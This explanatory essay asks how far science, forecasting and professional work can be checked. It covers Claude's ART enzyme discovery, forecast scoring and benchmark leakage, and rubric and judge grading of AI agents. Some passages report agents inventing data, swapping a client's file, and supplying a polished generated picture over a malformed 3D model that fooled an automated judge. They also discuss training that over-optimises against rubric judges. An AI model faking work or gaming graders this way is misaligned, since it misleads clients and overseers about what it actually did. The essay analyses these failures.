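On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system, which the company named ART, in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents spent 21 hours searching a DNA database. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and picked 20 for closer study. An agent noticed that one of these genes was next to short repeating pieces of DNA, an arrangement that resembles the gene-editing system CRISPR.

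Anyone with the sequences can easily check that the repeats exist. Finding out what they do requires laboratory experiments, which Anthropic's human scientists carried out. The company says that early results suggest the system may be programmable but that its function is unknown. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the results were very interesting but didn't yet demonstrate gene editing.

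Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his group had been studying the same system for four years. The group hadn't published its findings but had shared key ones with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his concern that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them and that it knew of no earlier publication on the system. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work.

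A literature search can show that a finding has already been published, but not that someone has made it and left it unpublished. If Mestre is right about the dates, his group found the system first, though Claude may still have found it independently. Only Anthropic has the training records that could settle whether it did, so an outside auditor would need access to them. Further experiments can show whether ART can edit genes, regardless of who found it first.

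### An estimate by spending

Research budgets give a rough idea of how much science is easy to check. The United States spent about $892 billion on research and development in 2022, according to the National Science Foundation. About 15 per cent went to basic research, 18 per cent to applied research and 67 per cent to development, which means turning knowledge into products and processes.

The breakdown by field is clearest for universities. They spend more than half of their research money on the life sciences, about a sixth on engineering, roughly 1 per cent on mathematics and 4 per cent on computing. The estimate below applies the mathematics and computing shares to all $294 billion spent on basic and applied research. It also assumes, as a guess, that software makes up a quarter of the $598 billion spent on development.

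| Work | Calculation | Billions of dollars | Share of total | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1% of 294 | 3 | 0.3% | Proof |
| Computing research | 4% of 294 | 12 | 1.3% | Tests and measurement |
| Software development | 25% of 598 | 149 | 17% | Tests |
| Everything else | 892 − 164 | 728 | 82% | Measurement, trials, judgement |

On these assumptions, about 18 per cent of the money goes to fields where a machine can check much of the work quickly. Nearly all of that checking uses tests that can pass wrong results. Proof covers a fraction of one per cent. The total falls to about 12 per cent if software is 15 per cent of development, and rises to about 25 per cent if software is 35 per cent.

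The arithmetic has other weaknesses. Companies do most American research and development, and their mix of fields differs from that of universities. Sorting by whole field also ignores that some steps of a project are easier to check than others. Part of a mathematician's salary pays for choosing problems, a step no proof assistant checks, while a biologist may spend weeks on analysis that someone else could rerun in an hour. Protein structure prediction falls under "everything else" even though it has one of the best scoring methods in science.

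Measuring by spending also gives the most weight to work that is expensive to check. The statistics count clinical trials as development, so part of the 82 per cent pays for checking. The 12 to 25 per cent range is therefore best read as the share of money that goes to fields with cheap checks. The share of scientific tasks with cheap checks could be quite different, either higher or lower.

### Simulation and automated laboratories

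Automated laboratories make experiments faster and cheaper to run. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days, about 21 a day, and 30 per cent of them produced their targets. Its robots could also repeat doubtful experiments, which human researchers seldom have the time or money to do. But if the analysis has a systematic fault, running more experiments produces more wrong conclusions. Leeman and colleagues judge that automatic analysis of X-ray patterns isn't yet reliable. A laboratory could reduce the problem by adding a second kind of measurement, such as chemical composition, and by making its software look for known compounds that fit the X-ray pattern equally well.

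Simulation can help choose which experiments are worth doing, within the limits of its model. The databases that supplied the A-Lab's targets represent every compound as perfectly ordered, because their calculations can't handle a position shared between two kinds of atom. That simplification led to most of the disputed cases. The lab failed to make 17 of its targets. Szymanski and colleagues attribute three of these failures to errors in the calculations and most of the others to slow reactions. Across all the targets, they saw no clear link between a compound's predicted stability and whether the lab could make it, though they had chosen only targets that were predicted to be stable or nearly so.

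Drug development has more to gain from a good filter. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* reviews two candidates, human tissue grown on small chips and computer models of patients, and attributes about 75 per cent of the cost of a new drug to failures. About 7 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase I are approved. A filter that removed half of the failures before Phase I and kept every good drug would leave about 53 to test, so companies would need to test 8 drugs per approval instead of 15. If the filter also removed a fifth of the good drugs, they would need to test nearly 10 per approval, and patients would lose effective treatments without anyone knowing, because those drugs would never reach a trial.

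To learn how often a filter rejects drugs that work, researchers would have to test some of the rejected drugs in trials. The drugs that pass still need trials too, and checking whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years requires following patients for five years.

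## Forecasts, investments and policies: truth that arrives late

Following patients for five years gives researchers many outcomes to compare, but someone who forecasts a 20 per cent chance of war gets only one, and neither war nor peace would contradict the forecast. Investors and governments have the same problem and often wait longer for an outcome.

### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the usual grade for a forecast of a yes-or-no event. If *p* is the probability the forecaster gave, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the score is (*p* − *y*)². A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. Anyone can get 0.25 by always answering 50 per cent.

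*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. An AI model, limited to information from before 11 June, gave a 20 per cent chance that Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026. The answer was no, so the forecast scored 0.2² = 0.04. If the answer had been yes, it would have scored 0.8² = 0.64.

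Squaring the distance between *p* and *y* gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20 per cent and reports *p* can expect a score of 0.2(1 − *p*)² + 0.8*p*², which equals (*p* − 0.2)² + 0.16. This is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* is 0.2. If the score were the plain distance, the expected score would be 0.2 + 0.6*p*, and the forecaster would do best to report a chance of zero.

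A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting one's real belief is the only way to get the best expected score. The logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, is strictly proper and penalizes false certainty heavily. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes a model trained with this score and keeps all probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999 to avoid infinite penalties.

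Under these rules, honesty is the best way to get a good average score, but not necessarily to finish first in a contest, because a forecaster who exaggerates every forecast and gets lucky can beat everyone who was honest.

### One outcome says little

The Iran forecast scored well, but it was based on a poor picture of the situation. Most of the model's evidence was about Trump's first term, and its notes treated the result of the 2024 election as unknown.

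The worse of two forecasters can also get the better score. Suppose the true chance of a meeting was 20 per cent, and one forecaster said 20 per cent while the other said 5. The second gets the better score whenever there is no meeting, which is four times in five. Over many such questions the first averages 0.16 and the second about 0.18, where lower is better, but a handful of questions is probably too few to reveal the difference.

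The number of questions needed to tell which of two forecasters is better depends on how much the difference between their scores varies from one question to the next. Suppose their average scores really differ by 0.02, and the per-question differences have a standard deviation of 0.2. After *n* independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.2/√*n*. A common threshold for ruling out luck is two standard errors. A difference of 0.02 meets that threshold when the standard error is 0.01, which takes 400 questions.

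Even with 400 questions, the measured difference has only a 50 per cent chance of reaching the threshold, because luck is as likely to lower it as to raise it. Raising that chance to 80 per cent takes nearly 800 questions. The questions must also be independent, since 20 questions about one election may provide little more evidence than one.

Afifi and colleagues trained their model on resolved Polymarket questions and report that it beat every leading model they tested. On 265 questions it scored 0.254, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. If the standard deviation is again 0.2, this lead is about a sixth of a standard error, and confirming it would take 40,000 questions. The leads over the other three models, 0.019 to 0.032, are more convincing. But all these scores are worse than 0.25, the score for always answering 50 per cent. The questions were hard because Afifi and colleagues had left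 out any with a market price near 0 or 100 per cent, but the market price still scored 0.189.

Investors usually have fewer results to go on. Suppose a fund manager beats the market by 4 percentage points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points. After *n* years the average excess return is 0.5√*n* standard errors above zero, so it takes 16 years to reach two standard errors. If the returns follow a bell curve, this skilled manager has a 31 per cent chance of doing worse than the market in any one year. Among 1,000 managers with no skill, about 23 would have a record at least that good after 16 years.

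Someone who makes many short-term bets can build up evidence faster. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a developer at Preseen, an AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, another betting site. This multiplied the money by about 55,000. If the bets are fair, no strategy has more than about one chance in 55,000 of doing that.

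That doesn't entirely rule out luck, because Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* says that millions of Americans use these sites, and people only hear about the winners. If a million of them had gambled that boldly, about 18 could have done it by luck. Skill is the more likely explanation because few people gamble that boldly, but the full list of bets would be much better evidence than the total.

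### Testing on the past

Developers can avoid waiting for outcomes by asking a model about events that have already happened. They can ask thousands of these questions in an afternoon, but the test works only if the model doesn't already know the answers.

A model may remember the answers from its training data. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that instructing a model to ignore information from after a certain date fails, because the model can't reliably identify that information. For research on share prices, which has the same problem, *The New Quant* (2025) recommends training data with strict publication cut-offs, and explanations that cite only evidence published before the decision.

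A model can't remember the answers to questions that were settled after its release, but it may still find them if it can search the web. Limiting the search to earlier dates isn't enough. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example in which such a search returned an article on how the Electoral College works near the top of the results. The article doesn't mention 6 January 2021, but its high ranking is a clue because it was relevant to the query only in light of what happened that day.

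Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction markets and their copies, removed results and lines of text dated after the cut-off, and had another language model judge whatever was left. Strict filters can also remove legitimate evidence. In the Iran example, the filters rejected two pages the model tried to open, one of them a Wikipedia article about America's withdrawal from the nuclear deal in 2018. A test on past questions can therefore underestimate a forecaster's skill as well as overestimate it.

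The choice of questions can reveal answers even when no document does. Suppose someone builds a test in 2026 from questions whose answers are already known, and includes "Will this company go bankrupt before 2030?" The answer must be yes, because a no can't be known until 2030. *Pitfalls* recommends using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

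Selection can also be less obvious. If someone writes a test's questions from later news reports, few will be about a company that closed down, because journalists stopped writing about it. Someone forecasting in 2024 could reasonably have been asked many questions about how that company would do in 2025. The test leaves out most of these, so it contains fewer unpleasant surprises than real life did.

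### Short horizons, consistency and prices

A forecaster can also prove herself on questions that resolve in weeks and ask to be trusted on questions that take years. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times, gives this some support. Superforecasters (people with the best records in forecasting contests) predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead, so their skill evidently extends to most of a year.

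Skill at ten-year forecasts is harder to judge. A forecaster can do well over short periods by finding the latest news and assuming that little will change, but that is poor preparation for forecasting a decade in which a lot will change. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* asked a system made by the company FutureSearch whether the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040. After five minutes, the system put the probability at 7 per cent. Its reasons were sensible, including the large number of viruses involved and the failure of fifty years of vaccine research. But nobody can score the forecast for up to 14 years, and the system will be long obsolete by then.

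Some mistakes show up immediately, because related forecasts must be consistent. If the system gave a 10 per cent chance of halving colds by 2035, that would contradict its 7 per cent chance of halving them by 2040, since anything that happens by 2035 has also happened by 2040.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures such contradictions by the profit an opponent could make from them. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a 60 per cent chance and no rain 50 per cent. An opponent can charge her 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. The opponent collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever the weather, a profit of 10 cents. In the paper's own measure, prices move against the opponent during trading, so the guaranteed profit is just over one cent, slightly above the threshold for failing the check.

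Consistency is easy to check and necessary for accurate forecasts, but it doesn't guarantee them. Someone who gives every event a 50 per cent chance, and its opposite 50 per cent too, passes the check that the two add up to 100 per cent without knowing anything about the events. Training a model to pass such checks could also just make its mistakes consistent with each other.

Market prices are a more demanding standard because they combine the opinions of people with money at stake. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, compares forecasters with market prices on ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute. For each market question, forecasters can see the price as it stood ten days before their forecast is due. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than they would have by copying that price, and none was demonstrably better once Dominus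 corrected for the number of comparisons.

The benchmark's own models scored 51.5 without seeing prices and 68.1 with them, on a scale where always answering 50 per cent scores 50. Copying the price unchanged would have scored about 71.

This makes the market price a good benchmark for forecasts whose outcomes are known, but a poor substitute for the outcome. If a forecaster is graded before the event by how close her forecast is to the market price, she loses marks for using information the price doesn't reflect, which is what an investor would pay for. Many questions also have no market, or one with too few traders for its price to be reliable. For example, a company deciding whether to build a factory can't look up a market price for the claim that the factory will pay for itself by 2045.

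### Training on resolved questions

Developers can also train forecasting models on resolved questions. The model makes several forecasts for each question, a program scores them against the outcome, and training makes the model more likely to produce forecasts like the better ones. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) used 10,000 real and 90,000 artificial questions. The best system combined seven models and reached a Brier score of 0.190. In simulated bets it made $52, a return of 10 per cent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a way to produce more training questions from the daily news.

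In those 2025 experiments on true-or-false questions, the model was given news articles, but newer systems also have to find their own evidence. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1,028 Polymarket events and had it forecast each one at several dates, using only the articles available by then. This produced 3,965 forecasting tasks, so the model could learn from each outcome several times.

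On new events, the model's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because many of the questions have more than two possible answers and the score adds up the squared errors for all of them. Assigning equal probability to every answer scores 0.771. A model trained on one date per event scored 0.668, so training on repeated forecasts helped, especially for predictions made more than two weeks before the outcome. The trained model came close to Claude Sonnet 4.6 but was less accurate than the crowd on Polymarket.

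Ye, Zhang and colleagues also tested how much of the improvement came from finding better articles and how much from judging them better, by varying the articles and the model separately. Better articles improved the score by 0.011 to 0.016, and better use of the same articles improved it by about 0.06. Part of the second gain may simply come from more cautious probabilities, because the trained model also scored 0.035 better without any articles.

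A proper score doesn't guarantee that training will produce honest probabilities. A popular training method compares the scores of a model's forecasts for one question and divides the differences by their spread. Suppose the true chance is 20 per cent and the model answers 19 per cent on some attempts and 21 per cent on others. The two answers' Brier scores differ by 0.032 if the event happens and by 0.008 if it doesn't. Dividing by the spread makes these differences equal, so the outcome in which the event happens counts for only a quarter of what it should. Under Ye, Zhang and colleagues' formula, the training target is then 0.05/(0.05 + 0.8), or about 6 per cent, instead of 20.

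In the experiments, models trained this way picked the most likely answer about as often as other models but were overconfident. Leaving out the division fixed this. A developer who measured only the share of correct picks would not have noticed the overconfidence.

The delay still affects what these models can learn. Afifi and colleagues set cut-offs 7 to 90 days before each question resolved. To train the same way on ten-year forecasts, a developer would need the evidence as it stood ten years ago and a model trained on nothing more recent.

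### Live contests

A live tournament avoids leaks because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting website's seasonal tournament, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among the hundreds of entrants. Questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

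Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, told reporters he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, according to Hindustan Times. His bot beat systems from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. This may mean that the underlying language models matter more than the start-ups' improvements to them, or that luck strongly affected the ranking. *AI forecasting in 2026* records that one of Metaculus's own bots came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 Cup and another came 33rd in spring 2026, though both used a simpler set-up.

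The people who enter the Cup may not be the best forecasters available. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with Preseen, describes recent AI successes as closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head contests. Metaculus runs a stricter contest in which a team of ten bots competes against a team of ten professional forecasters on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for each season.

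| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals have won every time, but in 2026 the margins became too small to distinguish from luck. Metaculus reports a 95 per cent interval of −4.87 to 2.37 for the spring result, based on 99 questions. That implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question, so confirming a gap of 1.25 points would take more than 800 questions. The professionals did better on 64 per cent of the spring questions, but the bots often won theirs by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

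In July the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the institute's article also acknowledges the dates and says that the comparison becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

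For questions that resolve within months, the best AI systems are probably about as good as skilled people, and much cheaper. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people are still better at forecasting years ahead, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

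### Policies: the outcome nobody sees

A forecaster who predicts unemployment of 5 per cent will eventually find out whether she was right. But a minister who claims that a tax cut lowered unemployment may never find out, however long the wait, because the answer depends on what unemployment would have been without the cut.

Conditional forecasts, which give the chance of one event if another happens, only partly solve this. Suppose a forecaster gives a recession a 30 per cent chance if the government cuts taxes and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. If the government cuts taxes, only the 30 per cent forecast can be scored. A minister deciding on the cut needs to know the difference between the two figures, which can't be scored whatever happens. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* also reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones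 when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

Both figures could be accurate and still be misleading. If governments tend to cut taxes when they expect a recession, recessions will be more common after tax cuts even if the cuts prevent some of them.

A randomised trial deals with this by letting chance decide who gets the policy. Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job-training course with 1,000 places, and the organisers hold a lottery. A year later, 60 per cent of the winners have jobs and 55 per cent of the losers do. The two groups were alike on average before the course, so the losers show roughly what would have happened to the winners without it. The course raised employment by about 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points.

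The trial estimates the course's average effect on these applicants. It doesn't show which winners would have found work anyway. It also doesn't show what would happen if the government trained everyone, because some winners may have taken jobs the losers would otherwise have got. If the course is supposed to improve people's whole careers, the organisers need to follow both groups for decades.

Many policies can't be randomised. Few voters would accept a lottery for prison sentences, for example. In such cases, economists look for a natural experiment, in which events happen to treat similar people differently.

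The best-known example is New Jersey's minimum wage, which rose from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in April 1992 while Pennsylvania's stayed the same. The economists David Card and Alan Krueger surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants on both sides of the border before and after the change. They counted the jobs at each restaurant, treating two part-time jobs as one full-time job.

| | Before | After | Change |
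|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.44 | 21.03 | +0.59 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.33 | 21.17 | −2.16 |

Employment rose by 0.59 jobs per restaurant in New Jersey and fell by 2.16 in Pennsylvania. Pennsylvania's fall is the estimate of what would have happened in New Jersey without the higher wage, so the policy's estimated effect is a gain of 0.59 + 2.16 = 2.75 jobs per restaurant, whereas standard theory had predicted a loss.

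Most of that figure comes from the fall in Pennsylvania. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that New Jersey's restaurants would have followed the same path, which nobody can observe. Economists can check whether the two states moved together in other years, but that is only indirect evidence.

Card and Krueger published their result in 1994. David Neumark and William Wascher later collected payroll records from restaurants in the two states and concluded that the higher wage had reduced employment. In 2000 the *American Economic Review* printed their paper with a reply from Card and Krueger, who had used official employment data and found little or no effect. Eight years after a simple change in the law, specialists still disagreed about its effect on jobs in one industry in one state. Economists continue to argue about minimum wages, partly because the effect of an 80-cent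 rise in 1992 may differ from that of a much larger rise today.

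## Professional work graded by rubrics and judges

A manager who pays for a report on the minimum wage has to judge its quality by reading it, because economists still disagree about the subject. Clients judge legal drafts, designs and business plans in much the same way. These judgements are expensive to collect, and two experts may disagree because they care about different things. A rubric is meant to make judgements more consistent by splitting one broad question into several narrow ones.

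### Turning an opinion into a score

Someone who knows the field usually writes the rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain and gives each criterion a weight. The grader decides which criteria the answer meets, and the score is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. A language model that does the grading is called a judge. It receives the task, the answer and the criteria, and returns a verdict on each criterion. A program then computes the score from the verdicts.

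Suppose a café owner asks whether to buy or lease an espresso machine for five years. Buying costs $9,000, plus $600 a year for servicing, and she can sell the machine for $2,000 at the end, so the net cost is $10,000. Leasing costs $190 a month with servicing included, or $11,400 over 60 months, which is $1,400 more than buying.

One consultant sends a thorough, polished memo but counts only 48 lease payments, so he puts the cost of leasing at $9,120 and recommends it. Another sends three untidy lines with the right totals and recommends buying.

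| Criterion | Weight | Polished memo | Plain memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a clear recommendation | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Gives the correct five-year totals | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Explains what happens if the café closes early | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| States its assumptions | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Looks professional | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 55 |

The wrong memo wins by 15 points even though the grader has applied every criterion correctly, because the criteria are badly weighted. For the plain memo to win, the totals would have to carry about 40 per cent of the marks, with the other four criteria keeping their relative proportions.

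The rubric also doesn't cover whether the café's wiring can power the machine, because whoever wrote it didn't think of that. Neither consultant considered the wiring either, and neither loses marks for it.

A careless judge can make the result worse. If it accepts the totals in a neat table without redoing the multiplication, it gives the polished memo 100. Judges may also prefer the longer answer or the one they read first.

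One remedy is to link criteria, so that a recommendation earns marks only if the totals behind it are right. The polished memo then drops to 45 and the plain one wins with 55. But this works only if the judge notices the wrong total.

### JobBench: linked criteria

*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 130 tasks from 35 occupations. The tasks are duties that workers said they would like to hand over to AI, such as checking a reporter's facts against source documents. Each task is graded on an average of about 36 yes-or-no criteria, which are grouped into chains. An agent earns a chain's marks only if it meets every criterion in the chain. If it has an independent 90 per cent chance of meeting each criterion in a chain of four, it earns the marks only 66 per cent of the time. An agent can therefore score low even when a lot of its work is partly correct.

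The best agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.9 per cent in May 2026. GPT-5.5 came second with 42.7 per cent.

A cheap language model did the grading, for $1.50 to $2 per full run. A stronger model would have cost about $40, and its scores agreed with the cheaper model's to within 0.7 per cent. Both models may still overlook the same errors, which comparing their scores would not reveal.

### GDPval: expert comparisons

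Experts can also compare two pieces of work directly, without a rubric. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. For 220 of them, experts in the relevant occupation ranked AI work against a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour, about a seventh of the seven hours a professional needs on average to do the task.

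In the original test, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, matching or beating the professional in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. Li and colleagues report that scores have since risen above 70. Claude did particularly well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. Prompting GPT-5 to check its work, including how each page looked, raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Clients care about appearance, so it was reasonable for the experts to reward it, but the win rate doesn't show how much of a model's success came from better content.

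Experts agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with them 66 per cent of the time. The difference in accuracy may be larger than these five percentage points. Suppose one piece of work in each pair is better, and each expert independently picks it with probability *q*. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so *q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.71, which makes *q* about 82 per cent. By the same reasoning, the automatic grader is right about 75 per cent of the time. These estimates ignore ties, and they are too high if the experts all tend to favour attractive formatting, because shared mistakes also count as agreement.

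### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 freelance projects, including jewellery designs, animated adverts and floor plans. The researchers started with a rubric for each project but found that work could meet the listed criteria and still fall below a professional standard. For similar reasons, software maintainers reject some patches that pass every test. Three evaluators now decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

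An evaluation took 11 minutes on average, for projects that took people a mean of 29 hours. Checking was this quick partly because an evaluator could stop at the first fatal flaw, and most of the AI work had obvious ones. Some files were empty, and some videos were far too short, such as 8 seconds when the client wanted 8 minutes. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluations to take longer as the work improves.

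The evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, far more often than the experts in GDPval, but chance could explain this because even the best agent completed only 2.5 per cent of the projects. Two people who each accepted 2.5 per cent at random would agree 95 per cent of the time. When evaluators compared two AI attempts instead, they agreed 56.9 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance.

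The audits are better evidence. The researchers rechecked every success, and in a sample of 50 projects they found no good work that evaluators had rejected. But with a sample that small, evaluators could still be wrongly rejecting work in up to 5.8 per cent of cases, which is more than twice the best score at the time.

By July 2026 the best score had risen to about 16 per cent, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 for GPT-5.5. The benchmark's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, doesn't give margins of error, but with 240 projects the margin for Fable 5 is about 5 points either way. The rise since 2025 is therefore too large to be luck, but Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 is only five projects and could be luck. Part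 of the rise may have come from giving the agents more time and money, and from adding a second agent that criticises each draft.

### A judge that new models fooled

The Center for AI Safety also built an AI agent to judge the work automatically. It opens the files in professional software and decides whether a client would accept them. The researchers adjusted the agent until it accepted about 3 per cent of the work from four earlier models, close to the rate for human evaluators. They then tested it on models they hadn't used for the adjustment.

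| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

People must have rejected at least 65 per cent of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted. The share of bad work that the judge accepted rose from at most about 3 per cent for the earlier models to at least 12 per cent for GPT-5.5, although the judge had not changed. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

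In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it built was crude and malformed. A judge who looks only at the picture, without opening the 3D file, can't see these flaws.

In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared agents with 48 human workers on 16 tasks and found similar behaviour. Some agents invented data, and some that couldn't read a client's file used a different one. The agents were at least 88 per cent faster than people and at least 90 per cent cheaper, but those figures don't include finding the faults afterwards. When the human workers used AI to automate their tasks, they became 17.7 per cent slower, largely because of time spent checking and debugging.

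### What the benchmarks leave out

All three benchmarks exclude work that is hard to test or grade.

| Benchmark | Main check | Some of the work left out |
|---|---|---|
| JobBench | A model applies a rubric | Duties the researchers couldn't digitise or evaluate |
| GDPval | Experts compare unlabelled work | Physical work, communication between people, confidential data |
| Remote Labor Index | People decide whether a client would accept it | Teamwork, client contact, results that take time to appear |

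The filters affect scores in different directions. Li and colleagues ran several agents on each proposed JobBench task and kept it only if the agents together met more than 90 per cent of the criteria. This removes impossible criteria, but also reasonable tasks that no current agent can do. The benchmark therefore can't show how common those tasks are, and its scores probably overstate how well agents can do the whole job.

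Mazeika and colleagues excluded 21 of 64 categories of freelance work. They left out search-engine optimisation because a client has to wait to see whether a website climbs the rankings. Excluding work with delayed results may also remove hard work. They left out content writing because AI could already do many of the projects. Including it would have raised the scores.

A clear brief also makes grading easier. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third benchmark in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on all three to go with real usefulness, but argue that even high scores wouldn't imply full automation, because the tasks are well defined and self-contained. Employees often have to work out what the task is. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave models less context, the models performed worse.

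To get closer to real jobs, Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and research planning. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65 per cent on the rubrics. They could not necessarily do 65 per cent of the jobs, because a chart with one wrong label may meet most criteria and still be unfit to publish. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models tested, including newer versions of both leaders, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

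### Training on rubric scores

Developers can also use rubrics to train models. In a method called Rubrics as Rewards, a judge replaces the automatic check used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and scores each answer from 0 to 1 against the rubric. As with forecasts, training favours the better of several attempts. If four attempts at a story score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, the average is 0.7, so the model becomes more likely to write like the first and less likely to write like the last two.

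Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, tried this with a small model that wrote short stories. The model's rubric score rose almost to the maximum, but its win rate in separate comparisons with the untrained model levelled off within a few hundred training steps. The stories also became more repetitive, and a few contained fragments of other languages.

The researchers then trained models on single criteria, such as plot coherence. The models kept improving on the chosen criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked after about 100 steps and then fell, a pattern known as over-optimisation.

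To fix this, they add a new criterion every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest. The judge, an unchanging copy of the original model, also compares answers in pairs instead of marking them separately. In a group of eight, an answer that beats five of the other seven on a criterion gets a reward of 5/7 for that criterion.

With this method the model kept improving for more than 1,000 steps. Its stories beat the untrained model's in 73.9 per cent of comparisons on one test, against 57.5 per cent for Rubrics as Rewards. Three professional annotators preferred its stories to the untrained model's 70.5 per cent of the time. On HealthBench, which grades answers to health questions, the new method raised the score by 14.6 per cent and Rubrics as Rewards by 8.3 per cent.

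The human preferences are good evidence that training improved the stories, although the annotators didn't compare the two training methods. The health result is harder to interpret because Motwani and colleagues built their 13 training criteria from the rubrics of HealthBench, the same benchmark they used to test the model.

The verdict also depended on whether the judges compared stories directly or scored them against a rubric. Claude 4.5 Opus, one of the judges, preferred the trained model's stories in 59.2 per cent of direct comparisons. When it scored them against a rubric, it gave the trained model 40.0 out of 100 and the untrained model 40.8.

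### How far rubrics can extend training

The optimistic view is that rubrics make it possible to train models on most professional work. Experts can describe good work even in fields where nobody can prove that an answer is right, and recognising a better draft is often easier than writing one. In Motwani and colleagues' tests, a model chose the best of several stories it had written, and its choices improved when it had more stories to compare. Training also depends on which answers score higher than others, so a judge that overrates every answer equally does little harm.

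The opposing view is that training rewards whatever graders notice. A judge can rank models well on average and still choose the wrong one of two attempts at the same task. If one attempt has a faked picture of a bathroom and the other a genuine but ugly one, a judge that never opens the 3D file will probably prefer the fake. Training on that preference would make fakes more common.

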